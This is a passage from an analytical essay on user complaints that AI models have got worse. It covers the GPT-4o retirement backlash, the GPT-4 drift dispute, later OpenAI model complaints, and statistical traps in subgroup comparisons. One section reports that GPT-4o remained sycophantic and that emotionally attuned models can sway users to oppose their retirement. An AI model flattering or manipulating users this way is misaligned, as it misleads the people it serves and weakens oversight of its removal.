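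Attachment doesn't account for the whole backlash. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that in one period around the backlash, 1,332 posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum (27.2 per cent) complained about a product version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 406 of these complaints involved therapy, companionship or other emotional engagement. Up to 70 per cent of these complaints may therefore have been ordinary ones about a product.

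Lai argues that the loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest. The language of rights appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9 per cent of other posts. It appeared in 51.6 per cent of posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. The argument is plausible, but complaints about losing a choice and claims to a right to choose are so similar in meaning that some association was likely whatever caused the protest.

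### How many people 0.1 per cent was

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time with 15 days' notice. One reason it gave was that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day. OpenAI did not say how many people that was, and news outlets' estimates varied widely.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated that 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users is about 100,000 people. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* applied the same percentage to 800 million weekly users and got 800,000.

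The lower estimate is too low if OpenAI's weekly count is right. *Scaling AI for everyone*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, gives more than 900 million weekly users. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on an average day, at most 700 million different people could use it in a week. Reaching 900 million requires an average of at least 129 million users a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is about 129,000 people. The number would reach 900,000 only if every weekly user came every day, or if OpenAI had calculated the percentage from weekly users. This range is approximate because 0.1 per cent could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent before rounding.

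The percentage also included many people who couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. The 129,000 to 900,000 people would be roughly 0.3 to 1.8 per cent of the 50 million consumer subscribers that OpenAI reported in the same month. A daily count also leaves out most occasional users, since someone who talked to GPT-4o one evening a week would appear in it on one day in seven.

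OpenAI's figure supports its claim that most people had moved on from GPT-4o, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining users stood to lose. Someone who talked to the model every night could lose a great deal.

### Which losses fade

A long-term user who says that an update made things worse may have suffered any of four losses, and they call for different measurements.

| Loss | Example | Does it fade? | How to measure it |
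|---|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | The assistant gets totals wrong whatever the prompt | Not without another change to the product | Run the user's tasks repeatedly on both versions, with the best prompt for each |
| Relearning cost | The bookkeeper checks dates that no longer need checking | Usually, with practice | Add up the extra time and missed errors until her results level off |
| Lost preference | The answers are equally correct but colder | Sometimes, as people get used to the new style | Let her choose between unlabelled answers to her own requests, and repeat this weeks later |
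| Grief | A user mourns a companion | It varies, and two weeks of data can't settle it | Survey the same people before the change and for months afterwards |

Users can adapt to each update and still lose time overall if updates come quickly. Suppose the bookkeeper spends an hour adapting to a new version, which then saves her two minutes a day. She needs 30 days to make up the hour. A user who moved to GPT-5.1 when GPT-4o disappeared on 13 February 2026 had only 26 days, because GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If the bookkeeper had to switch that often, she would never make up the lost time, even though each version was better than the last.

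Preferences can also change with exposure. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots lost most of their advantage over cold ones within four weeks. Users' preference for an old model version may partly fade in the same way, but the participants in that experiment had not used one version for months before losing it.

A preference test needs to hide which version wrote each answer because people's sense of a model's personality can be unreliable. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, found that 22 per cent of discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting while the version stayed the same. Some of these users may have noticed a change to the system prompt or memory, and others chance variation. A blind test can't measure grief, however, because users can mourn the old version even if they can't tell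 it from the new one without labels.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who are healthy and manage their emotions well might be fine after losing a favourite chatbot, but some very attached users could grieve as they would for a friend. Average distress across all users would hide the second group.

### Users who miss a flaw

Long-term users may miss behavior that was bad for them. GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the April 2025 rollback, and people tend to prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. A user could sincerely report a loss even though a less flattering model would serve her better. Users' attachment may even make a harmful model harder to remove. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence people so strongly that they oppose its retirement.

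There is some evidence of serious harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, compiled roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of which involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for a long time, so it could account for most cases even if it was no more dangerous than other models. The count also doesn't show whether the people who protested were among those harmed.

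This objection is strongest against lost preference and grief. It is much weaker against the other losses, because a prompt that stopped working or an error in an invoice harms the user no matter how flattering the old version was.

Even when a vendor has good reason to remove something, it can cause avoidable harm by removing it badly. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled, 15 had safety or regulatory reasons. In 20 of the 30, the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Disruptions without such help caused more immediate distress on several measures. That comparison covered only 19 events, and the companies that offered help may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite. People who were warned before an immersive conversation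 with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose conversation ended suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached.

Many users also objected to how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classified about 57,400 posts from the Keep4o movement, identified transition management as a separate theme, with complaints about short notice, the pace of retirement and replacements that were not ready.

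Advance notice alone doesn't prevent grief. The companion service Soulmate announced its closure about a week ahead, yet many of the 58 users in a study by Jaime Banks described the loss as a death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that companies should design endings that give users explicit closure and direct them towards other people. It reports that no major platform had done so.

Notice can also do harm when the old version is dangerous, because people keep using it in the meantime. Giving two weeks' warning before withdrawing the flattering update of April 2025 would have been a mistake. OpenAI evidently judged GPT-4o's final retirement less urgent, since it had kept the model available for six months after restoring it. During that time, the company added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, which could help people who missed GPT-4o's tone but not those who believed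 they were losing a particular companion.

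## Why complaints can rise when nothing got worse

Complaints can also rise when a product hasn't changed, and the people complaining can be sincere. Language models fail some of the time with or without an update, and each user sees only the failures that happen to her.

### Runs of bad luck

Suppose a million people each give an assistant 20 tasks in a week, and it has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task. The average user sees two failures. The chance that a particular user sees seven or more is

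Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0024, summed over *k* from 7 to 20

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks fail. About 2,400 of the million therefore have such a week through luck alone.

These users have good reason to think the assistant got worse. They averaged two failures the week before, the same as everyone else, and 87 per cent of them had three or fewer, so most saw their failures more than double. If one in eighty of them posts about it, a forum gets thirty complaints, as many as the bookkeeper found. But if all thirty people describe the same unusual fault, such as a wrong column order, luck is a poor explanation for her thread.

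Over a year, about 12 per cent of users would have at least one week this bad. Bad weeks are more common if the difficulty of people's work varies from week to week. If half of all weeks are easy, with a 95 per cent success rate, and half are hard, with an 85 per cent rate, the average is still 90 per cent, but about 11,000 users per million have seven or more failures in a given week.

A bad week is still some evidence of a decline. If an update cut a user's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent, her chance of seeing seven or more failures would rise from 0.24 to 8.7 per cent. But the chance that a user with a bad week was harmed also depends on how many people the update harmed. If it harmed one user in a thousand, about 90 of the million would be harmed users who had a bad week, and nearly 2,400 would be unharmed users who had one through bad luck. If it harmed one in ten, four out of five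 people with a bad week would be users it had harmed.

Luck produces complaints at a steady rate, so a sudden rise needs another cause, and growth in the number of users is an obvious candidate. On 12 July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced 6 million active users in a post about Codex and ChatGPT Work, the company's office agent (quoted in Willison, 2026). At the success rate in the example, about 14,000 of them would have seven or more failures in a week, up from about 7,000 when there were 3 million users.

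### First impressions and harder work

Many people become enthusiastic about a new model because their first results were unusually good. If an assistant succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks, about 38 per cent of new users will get at least nine good answers to their first ten requests. This group averages 93 per cent on those requests, but 80 per cent on the next ten. This is called regression toward the mean. Extreme results depend partly on luck that doesn't last, so more ordinary results tend to follow. People who started badly see an improvement, but some of them have already left.

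This may partly explain why praise for a new model so often turns into complaints. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that this happened within days of GPT-6 Astra's release, and that every new model gets such complaints to some degree. But a popular launch can also overload a vendor's servers and make the service worse, so the timing alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

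As people come to trust an assistant, they may also give it harder work. Suppose it succeeds at 95 per cent of easy tasks and 70 per cent of hard ones. If a user's share of hard tasks grows from 10 to 40 per cent, the assistant's overall success rate for that user falls from 92.5 to 85 per cent. If an update raises the two rates to 96 and 72 per cent over the same period, the overall rate still falls, to 86.4 per cent, although the assistant got better at both kinds of task.

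Customers' Codex setups grew more complex in 2025, which offers some evidence that complaints can rise even when the model has not got worse. Tibo says sessions had not grown longer on average, but simple setups did better in the team's tests, so the tools customers added could plausibly have made their results worse. Tibo doesn't report whether the customers who added tools were the ones complaining.

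Fading novelty probably has a smaller effect. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly chatbots were not updated, and their ratings fell only a little.

### Publicity and rumour

A vendor can increase the number of reports just by asking for them. The Codex team released a rebuilt feedback command, encouraged people to use it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Asking for reports was a good way to find bugs, but it made the number of reports useless for measuring whether Codex was getting worse.

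An example from medicine shows more clearly how publicity can affect complaints. In 2007, patients in New Zealand began receiving a new formulation of the thyroid drug Eltroxin with the same active ingredient. Reports of side effects, which had been very rare for decades, rose to more than a thousand. *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare* (Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, 2012) found that reports increased after television coverage, especially of symptoms the programmes had mentioned. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the coverage clearly affected what people reported.

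Expectations can also change how people judge a chatbot. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, told some participants that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motives. People who believed it was caring rated it as more trustworthy and effective, even though the chatbot was the same. A rumour that a company has secretly weakened its model could work similarly by making users notice errors they would have ignored a week earlier. However, the experiment didn't test such rumours, and beliefs about motives may affect people differently from beliefs about ability.

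### What a blind test could show

Blind tests can separate what people see in an answer from what they expect of the model. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, runs them on a large scale. Visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer before learning which model wrote it. The site converts the votes into ratings. A version that leads another by 20 points should win about 53 per cent of the votes between them, so nearly half go to the lower-rated version.

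These votes measure the preferences of many people with different questions, so they can't show whether a long-term user would recognise the version she is used to. Even if she failed a blind test herself, she might still be right about the update. Suppose it visibly changed 5 per cent of the answers to her requests. If she spotted every change and guessed the rest of the time, she would pick the right version in 52.5 per cent of comparisons. It would take about 3,100 comparisons to distinguish that reliably from guessing. A blind test of twenty answers could refute a claim that the model is now obviously worse at everything, but it is too small to detect an occasional fault reliably.

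### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, replied that each new version was smarter than the last and suggested that people notice more problems the more they use a model. Within days, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and appeared to show that the users were right.

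In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests counted a change in behaviour as a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, and the table combines the original and revised results.

| Test of GPT-4 | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising primes, with only primes in the test | 97.6% | 2.4% |
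| Telling primes from composite numbers | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that works exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code that works after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |

The original test used only prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always guessed "composite" would have scored zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites and that only the default guess had changed.

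The revised test, which mixed primes and composite numbers, only partly supports them. The June version's 51 per cent is about what a model would score on an evenly mixed set by always giving the same answer. But the March version's 84 per cent is far too high for a model that nearly always guessed "prime", so the update probably reduced accuracy with this prompt. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the June version no longer following the instruction to reason step by step. The June version may still have been able to reason, but users who sent the same prompt got worse answers.

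The objection to the coding test was stronger. The June version had started wrapping its code in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display it. The test ran each answer as delivered, so the marks made the code fail. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March one.

For some customers, however, the 10 per cent was the relevant figure. A company whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would have lost about four fifths of its working results after the update. If the bookkeeper's spreadsheet imports whatever the assistant writes, a friendly sentence above the table could break every import, even if all the numbers are correct. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that it is little comfort to a frustrated user that the model can still do the task with a different prompt. The fix may take only one line of code, but someone first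 has to work out that the formatting changed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

Users of GPT-5.6 Sol had several real changes to complain about. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's mean time to complete a request rose from 17.95 to 59.26 seconds between 12 and 19 July. The slowest tenth of requests took at least 154.13 seconds, up from 32.58. Users pay partly for speed, so this was a regression even if the answers were as good as before.

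Measurements don't always support complaints about speed. In 2025, Codex users reported long waits, but Tibo found that response times had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those users could have waited longer even though the servers were faster.

OpenAI also cut the amount of text that Sol could handle at once. Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits and easing restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the limit from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens to reduce usage. Vaughan's figures for the effective limits, 353,400 and 258,400 tokens, agree with this because they are exactly 95 per cent of those numbers. Sottiaux had mentioned the cut publicly by 13 July, although Vaughan calls it silent, and users who didn't follow Sottiaux on X could easily have missed it.

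The lower limit would not have affected anyone whose sessions stayed under 258,400 tokens. A session of 300,000 tokens used to fit but would now need compaction, which can make answers worse. It is plausible that long sessions got worse, but neither Vaughan's figures nor OpenAI's statements measure the size of any loss.

Sottiaux also confirmed that OpenAI had run a test that briefly reduced how much Sol reasoned, and had then restored the original setting. This could explain why some users saw a decline that others couldn't reproduce. If the test covered only some users, the others might have had the normal setting all along, and anyone who checked after the test would have seen no decline. But Android Authority doesn't report how many people were in the test, how long it lasted or whether it made Sol's answers worse.

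The efficiency changes that Sottiaux announced on 12 July are harder to assess. He promised to quantify their effect later, and Android Authority reports that they gave users about 10 per cent more usage. That figure reflects a saving in computing power, which isn't evidence that quality fell. A vendor can make such a saving without changing the answers, for example by scheduling requests better.

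### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI confirmed faults behind the complaints about GPT-6 Astra much sooner than Anthropic had confirmed its own in 2025. On 12 September, Sottiaux said his team had worked with some affected users and found and fixed several defects, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (财闻, 2026). The complaints therefore had some basis, but the confirmation doesn't show how many users the defects affected or how much they lowered quality.

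Complaints continued after the fixes. On 15 September, 快科技 reported that OpenAI had released a new version of its ChatGPT and Codex software that day, and that some users found it better but not fully fixed. Faults may have remained, or some people may still have been reacting to bad answers they got before the fixes.

Many users believed that OpenAI was secretly sending their requests to weaker models. 快科技 reported that Chinese-language users complained most about this, while users abroad had more trouble connecting. The idea isn't absurd, since requests can go to the wrong servers by accident, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. But 快科技 relied on forum posts for the claim and suggested a shortage of computing power as the cause without showing that the shortage existed. OpenAI admitted several defects, but that doesn't confirm deliberate rerouting.

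Some users tried to prove they had received a weaker model by using a web page that asks the model for random numbers. Language models tend to favour certain numbers, and the page compares the results with those of known GPT models. This could work in principle, but 快科技 gives no error rate. If 100,000 suspicious users ran the test and it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them, 2,000 people would have a screenshot that seemed to confirm their suspicion. Even a correct result would only identify the model and wouldn't show that its answers had got worse.

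### How often the complaints were right

The outcomes of the best-known complaint clusters vary:

| Complaints | What the company later said |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, December 2023 | OpenAI acknowledged reports of "laziness" but said it had not updated the model since 11 November |
| Claude 3, April 2024 | Anthropic denied changing the model or its serving software |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Anthropic confirmed three faults |
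| Codex, September–October 2025 | OpenAI found several small problems but no single large one |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Anthropic confirmed three harmful changes |
| Codex, May 2026 | OpenAI did not confirm a decline |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | OpenAI confirmed a temporary cut in reasoning and a lower text limit |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI confirmed several defects |

The complaints of May 2026 show how hard the unconfirmed cases are to judge. aiscroll's *ChatGPT Pro Quietly Drops 'Heavy' Thinking as r/codex Erupts With Nerf Complaints* (2026) describes Codex users who reported repeated wrong edits, invented file paths and a sudden drop in quality on tasks that had worked a week earlier. At the same time, ChatGPT Pro subscribers noticed that an option for longer reasoning had disappeared. Its removal could have made Codex users more suspicious of ordinary errors, or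 both groups could have noticed effects of a real change. OpenAI has not confirmed a decline, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right.

In most of the eight cases, the company confirmed at least some real problem, but that share isn't a good estimate of how often complaints are right. Companies have more to write about when they find a fault, and journalists have more reason to cover it. Suppose 30 of 100 complaint clusters have a real fault behind them. If companies publish an explanation for 24 of those 30 and for 7 of the other 70, 77 per cent of the published cases involve a real fault, compared with 30 per cent of all cases. The published record also misses faults that companies never found and faults that affected too few people to attract attention.

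A thorough investigation also tends to find something wrong, whether or not it caused the complaints. When the Codex team reviewed more than 100 code changes to one part of its system, it found that two extra newline characters were being added to the model's input and concluded that they had no effect on performance. If a user had found them first, they would have looked like proof that the model had gotten worse. To learn how much a confirmed bug explains, a company would have to search just as hard in a month with few complaints.

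## How subgroup comparisons mislead in both directions

A loss confined to a few users barely moves an average, so a vendor that takes complaints seriously will usually split its results by type of user. If an update hurt long-term users but not newcomers, the two groups' results should differ. But a split can also suggest losses that never happened, and it easily misses real ones when the groups are small.

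### A changing mix of users

Suppose a vendor surveys its users before and after an update:

| | Share of users before | Satisfied before | Share of users after | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term users | 70% | 70% | 40% | 66% |
| New users | 30% | 90% | 60% | 88% |
| All users | 100% | 76% | 100% | 79.2% |

Satisfaction fell in both groups, yet the average rose by 3.2 points because new users, who are easier to please, grew from 30 to 60 per cent of the total. With the new mix and the old satisfaction rates, the average would have been 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 82 per cent. The change in mix therefore added 6 points, and the declines within the groups subtracted 2.8.

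Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about a similar effect in 1951. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains when to trust the split figures. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, or less likely in every subgroup, it must have the same effect in the whole population, provided that it doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. If an advertising campaign brought in the new users, the vendor should believe the split figures. Even if the update itself attracted them, satisfaction among long-term users still fell.

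Splitting results by something that the update changes can create the opposite error. Suppose 50 per cent of tasks are easy, 30 per cent are moderate and 20 per cent are hard, and only the easy ones fit into a short session. An update lets the assistant finish moderate tasks in short sessions and raises its success rate on them from 70 to 80 per cent. The success rate stays at 90 per cent on easy tasks and 50 per cent on hard ones. In short sessions, the success rate falls from 90 to 86 per cent because moderate tasks have joined the easy ones. In long sessions, it falls from 62 to 50 per cent because only hard tasks remain. Both session groups look worse although no type of task got worse, and the overall rise from 76 to 79 per cent is the correct result.

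An A/B test normally avoids these problems because random assignment gives both versions the same mix of users. However, vendors often give the new version to a small share of users at first and increase that share during the test. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, by experimenters at Microsoft, warns that this makes it easy to pick the wrong winner.

Suppose 100,000 people use a product each day, and the old version satisfies 75 per cent of them on a Saturday and 85 per cent on a Monday. The new version is two points worse on both days. If 10 per cent of users get the new version on Saturday and 50 per cent get it on Monday, its pooled satisfaction rate is 81.3 per cent, compared with 78.6 per cent for the old version, because most of its data come from the better day. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders*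 (2020) describes the same bias. Comparing the versions within each day and then averaging the differences avoids the bias.

### Twenty groups and a false alarm

A vendor that splits its results many ways will find differences that are only noise. If an update has no effect and the vendor tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

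About half of these spurious results will look like losses.

The best-known example comes from medicine. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, gave aspirin to 8,587 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 8,600. The Lancet's editors wanted to publish results for separate types of patient, according to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*. The researchers agreed, on condition that the first line of the table compared patients by birth sign. The counts of deaths in the first five weeks appear in a table of chance findings by EBCTCG, a collaboration that pools breast cancer trials:

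| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin clearly saved lives overall but seemed not to help people born under Libra or Gemini. In an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the heart drug atenolol appeared to cut deaths in the first two days by 71 per cent among Leos and by an average of 24 per cent among people with other signs. Over the first week, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit.

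Analysts often make the simpler mistake of concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, without testing the difference directly. The research methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons why so many studies seem to find differences between groups. Suppose satisfaction falls by 3 points among long-term users and by 1 point among new users, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. Only the first drop is significant. But the difference between the drops is 2 points, with a standard error of √(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2, so chance could easily explain it.

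Testing the difference is still not enough if the analyst picked the groups for their results. ISIS-2 reported a 9 per cent rise in the odds of death for patients born under Libra or Gemini and a 28 per cent fall for everyone else. A test of the difference between those effects gives a *p*-value below 0.005, but this doesn't account for the 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve.

The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. For 66 pairs the threshold is about 0.0008, and the star-sign result does not meet it. The decline on physics questions between two Llama versions had a *p*-value of about 0.03 in Cacioli's data. It is not significant after the correction either, because Cacioli looked at four subjects, which makes the threshold 0.0125.

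With 20 subgroups, the strict Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a vendor needs about 1.9 times as many users to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real loss. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding. The analyst chooses an acceptable share, *q*, and ranks the *p*-values from all *L* tests from smallest to largest. The method finds the largest rank *r* at which the *p*-value is no more than *q* × *r*/*L*, and every result up to that rank counts as a finding. If the four smallest of 20 *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, the rest are larger than 0.1, and *q* is 5 per cent, this method keeps three findings and Bonferroni keeps one.

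Subgroups often overlap, since the same person can be a long-term user, a programmer and a German speaker. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes a test that accounts for this overlap. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the cases thousands of times, keeping the group labels fixed, and records the largest gap in any group each time. A gap in the actual data counts only if it exceeds the largest gap in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles.

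### Partial pooling

Small groups produce the most extreme results, good and bad, because their averages are the noisiest. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each group's result towards the overall average, and it moves noisy results furthest:

estimate = *γz* + (1 − *γ*)*m*, with *γ* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *d*)

Here *z* is the group's own result, *m* is the average across groups, *σ* is the spread of true effects across groups, and *d* is the variance of the group's result due to sampling.

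Suppose an update raised success by 2 points on average, and true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A group with 50 users on each version shows a 12-point drop, with a standard error of 8. The weight *γ* on the group's own result is 9/(9 + 64), or about 0.12, and the rest goes to the overall average, so the pooled estimate is a gain of 0.3 points. If a group with 3,200 users on each version shows the same drop, its standard error is 1, its weight is 0.9 and the pooled estimate is a loss of 10.6 points.

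There is some evidence that pooling works. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), results from pairs of identical drug trials suggest that pooled estimates can predict better than standard ones. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested pooling on 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100. They divided the answers into 63 groups by model and type of conversation and used a tenth of the ratings to estimate each group's average. In the quarter of groups with the noisiest estimates, pooling reduced the average width of the 95 per cent intervals from 15 points to 7.

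Much of that gain came from extra information, such as a language model's guess at each rating and the length of the answer. On a benchmark with 34 task types, pooling alone barely improved the estimates. Kawano and colleagues got most of their improvement there by adding data such as how often earlier models had solved the same questions, which reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points.

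Pooling can hide a real regression because it assumes that the groups' effects vary around a common average. That is reasonable for a change of tone, but not for a bug that breaks the product for only one group. If the 50 users in the example all relied on a feature that the update removed, the 12-point drop could be real, and pooling would have turned it into a small gain. A vendor should treat the pooled estimate as a reason to collect more data on the group.

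### How a real loss goes unnoticed

Most A/B tests have enough users to measure an average effect but far too few to measure an effect on a small group. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80 to 82 per cent, a vendor needs about 12,000 users, half on each version. If 5 per cent of users are long-term, each version has only 300 long-term users.

Now let the update lower their success rate from 80 to 77 per cent. The standard error of the measured change is

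√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23)/300] ≈ 3.4 percentage points

so the result is significant only if the measured drop exceeds about 6.6 points. The true drop is 3 points, and the test has about a 14 per cent chance of detecting it. To raise that to 80 per cent, the vendor would need about 5,900 long-term users, which means a test with nearly 120,000 users in all.

A finding of "no significant loss among long-term users" is therefore very weak evidence that they are safe. The vendor would get that result 86 per cent of the time if these users had lost 3 points and 97.5 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, the chance of a loss is still 47 per cent afterwards.

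If the test does detect the loss, it will exaggerate it, because a measured drop counts as significant only if it exceeds 6.6 points, over twice the true loss.

Measuring how much two groups differ can take even more data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers two groups of equal size. Estimating the average effect means comparing two halves of the sample, but estimating the difference between the groups' effects means comparing four quarters, which doubles the standard error. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the vendor needs 4² = 16 times as many users to detect it equally reliably. For example, if new users gain 2.5 points and long-term users gain 1.5, the vendor needs about 190,000 users instead of 12,000. With 12,000, its chance of detecting the difference is 10 per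 cent.

The factor of 16 doesn't apply when an update helps one half of the users and harms the other. If new users gain 5 points and long-term users lose 1, the average gain is still 2 points, but the difference between the groups is 6. A test that can detect the average gain will almost certainly detect that difference, though harm is much easier to miss in small groups.

A vendor that wants to show an update is safe should set the largest loss it would tolerate and test whether each group's result rules out a larger one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) contrasts this with releasing an update whenever no test detects harm. If every group must pass its own test, the vendor doesn't need to correct for the number of groups, because a harmful update is released only if the harmed group passes by mistake.

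Requiring an update to pass in every slice also makes good updates fail more often. In one of the paper's simulated cases, each observation is a gain or a loss of 0.2, the update improves every slice by an average of 0.01, and the vendor tolerates an average loss of up to 0.02. With 512 observations per slice and a 5 per cent significance level, the update passes in any one slice about 96 per cent of the time. With 32 independent slices, it passes in all of them only about a quarter of the time. With 2,048 observations per slice, it would almost always pass in all 32.

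### Who counts as a long-term user

An analyst can define long-term users as people who joined at least three, six or twelve months ago, and may be tempted to keep whichever definition gives a statistically significant result. In a joke example from Data Colada, a researcher gets *p* = 0.14, splits the sample at the median of father's age, and gets *p* = 0.048. If there is no real effect, testing five unrelated definitions at the 5 per cent level gives a 23 per cent chance of at least one false finding. Overlapping cut-offs give a smaller chance, but still more than 5 per cent.

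A cut-off also throws away information, since it treats someone who joined last week like someone who joined five months ago. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of medical studies, recommends analysing such traits on their natural scale. A vendor could plot each person's change in satisfaction against the number of months since they joined.

Counting only the people who remain after an update can make a loss look like a gain. Meta's "depth" measure, for example, can rise when an update drives people away. The vendor should choose the group before the update and follow everyone in it, including those who leave.

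Analysts also confuse long use with heavy use. Suppose heavy users lose 6 points after an update, regardless of when they joined, and light users lose none. If 60 per cent of long-term users and 20 per cent of new users are heavy users, long-term users lose an average of 3.6 points and new users 1.2. Time since joining made no difference, but an analyst who saw only these averages might blame old habits. To find the real cause, the analyst has to compare long-term and new users within the heavy group and within the light group, which makes the groups smaller still.

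Short tests make subgroup comparisons more misleading because they over-represent heavy users. According to *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, doubling a test's length usually only halves the resulting bias.

A vendor can't replace a random sample with the conversations users complained about. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which answers users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. Their satisfaction estimates stayed biased no matter how many ratings they added, and the 95 per cent intervals missed the true value far more than 5 per cent of the time.

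### Searching for groups nobody listed

The group that an update harms may not match any category the vendor records. The bookkeeper's trouble might affect everyone who pastes in tables with merged cells, and vendors don't ask about that at sign-up. Researchers call such differences within a recorded category hidden stratification. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of tumour. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on medically important subsets of the labels that developers had used. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that the clinically important cases in medical imaging don't always match the patient data available to developers.

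Automated slice discovery searches for groups of examples on which a model performs poorly. *HiBug2* (2025) divides the methods into two families. One clusters the model's failures and then looks for a description of each cluster. The other tags every example and then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tags, and 20 yes-or-no tags already give 9,120 possible groups defined by three tags.

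*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) adapted the idea to compare two language models. For each word in a large collection of text, Tjuatja and Neubig combined a numerical summary of its context with the probability that each model gave it. They trained a separate small network to find recurring patterns in these data, kept the patterns where the models clearly differed, and had a language model describe them. The resulting groups were very specific, such as the word "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements. The method found differences even between models whose overall scores were nearly identical. However, Tjuatja and Neubig judged the results largely by reading them, and how well a model predicts words doesn't directly measure how useful it is to a bookkeeper.

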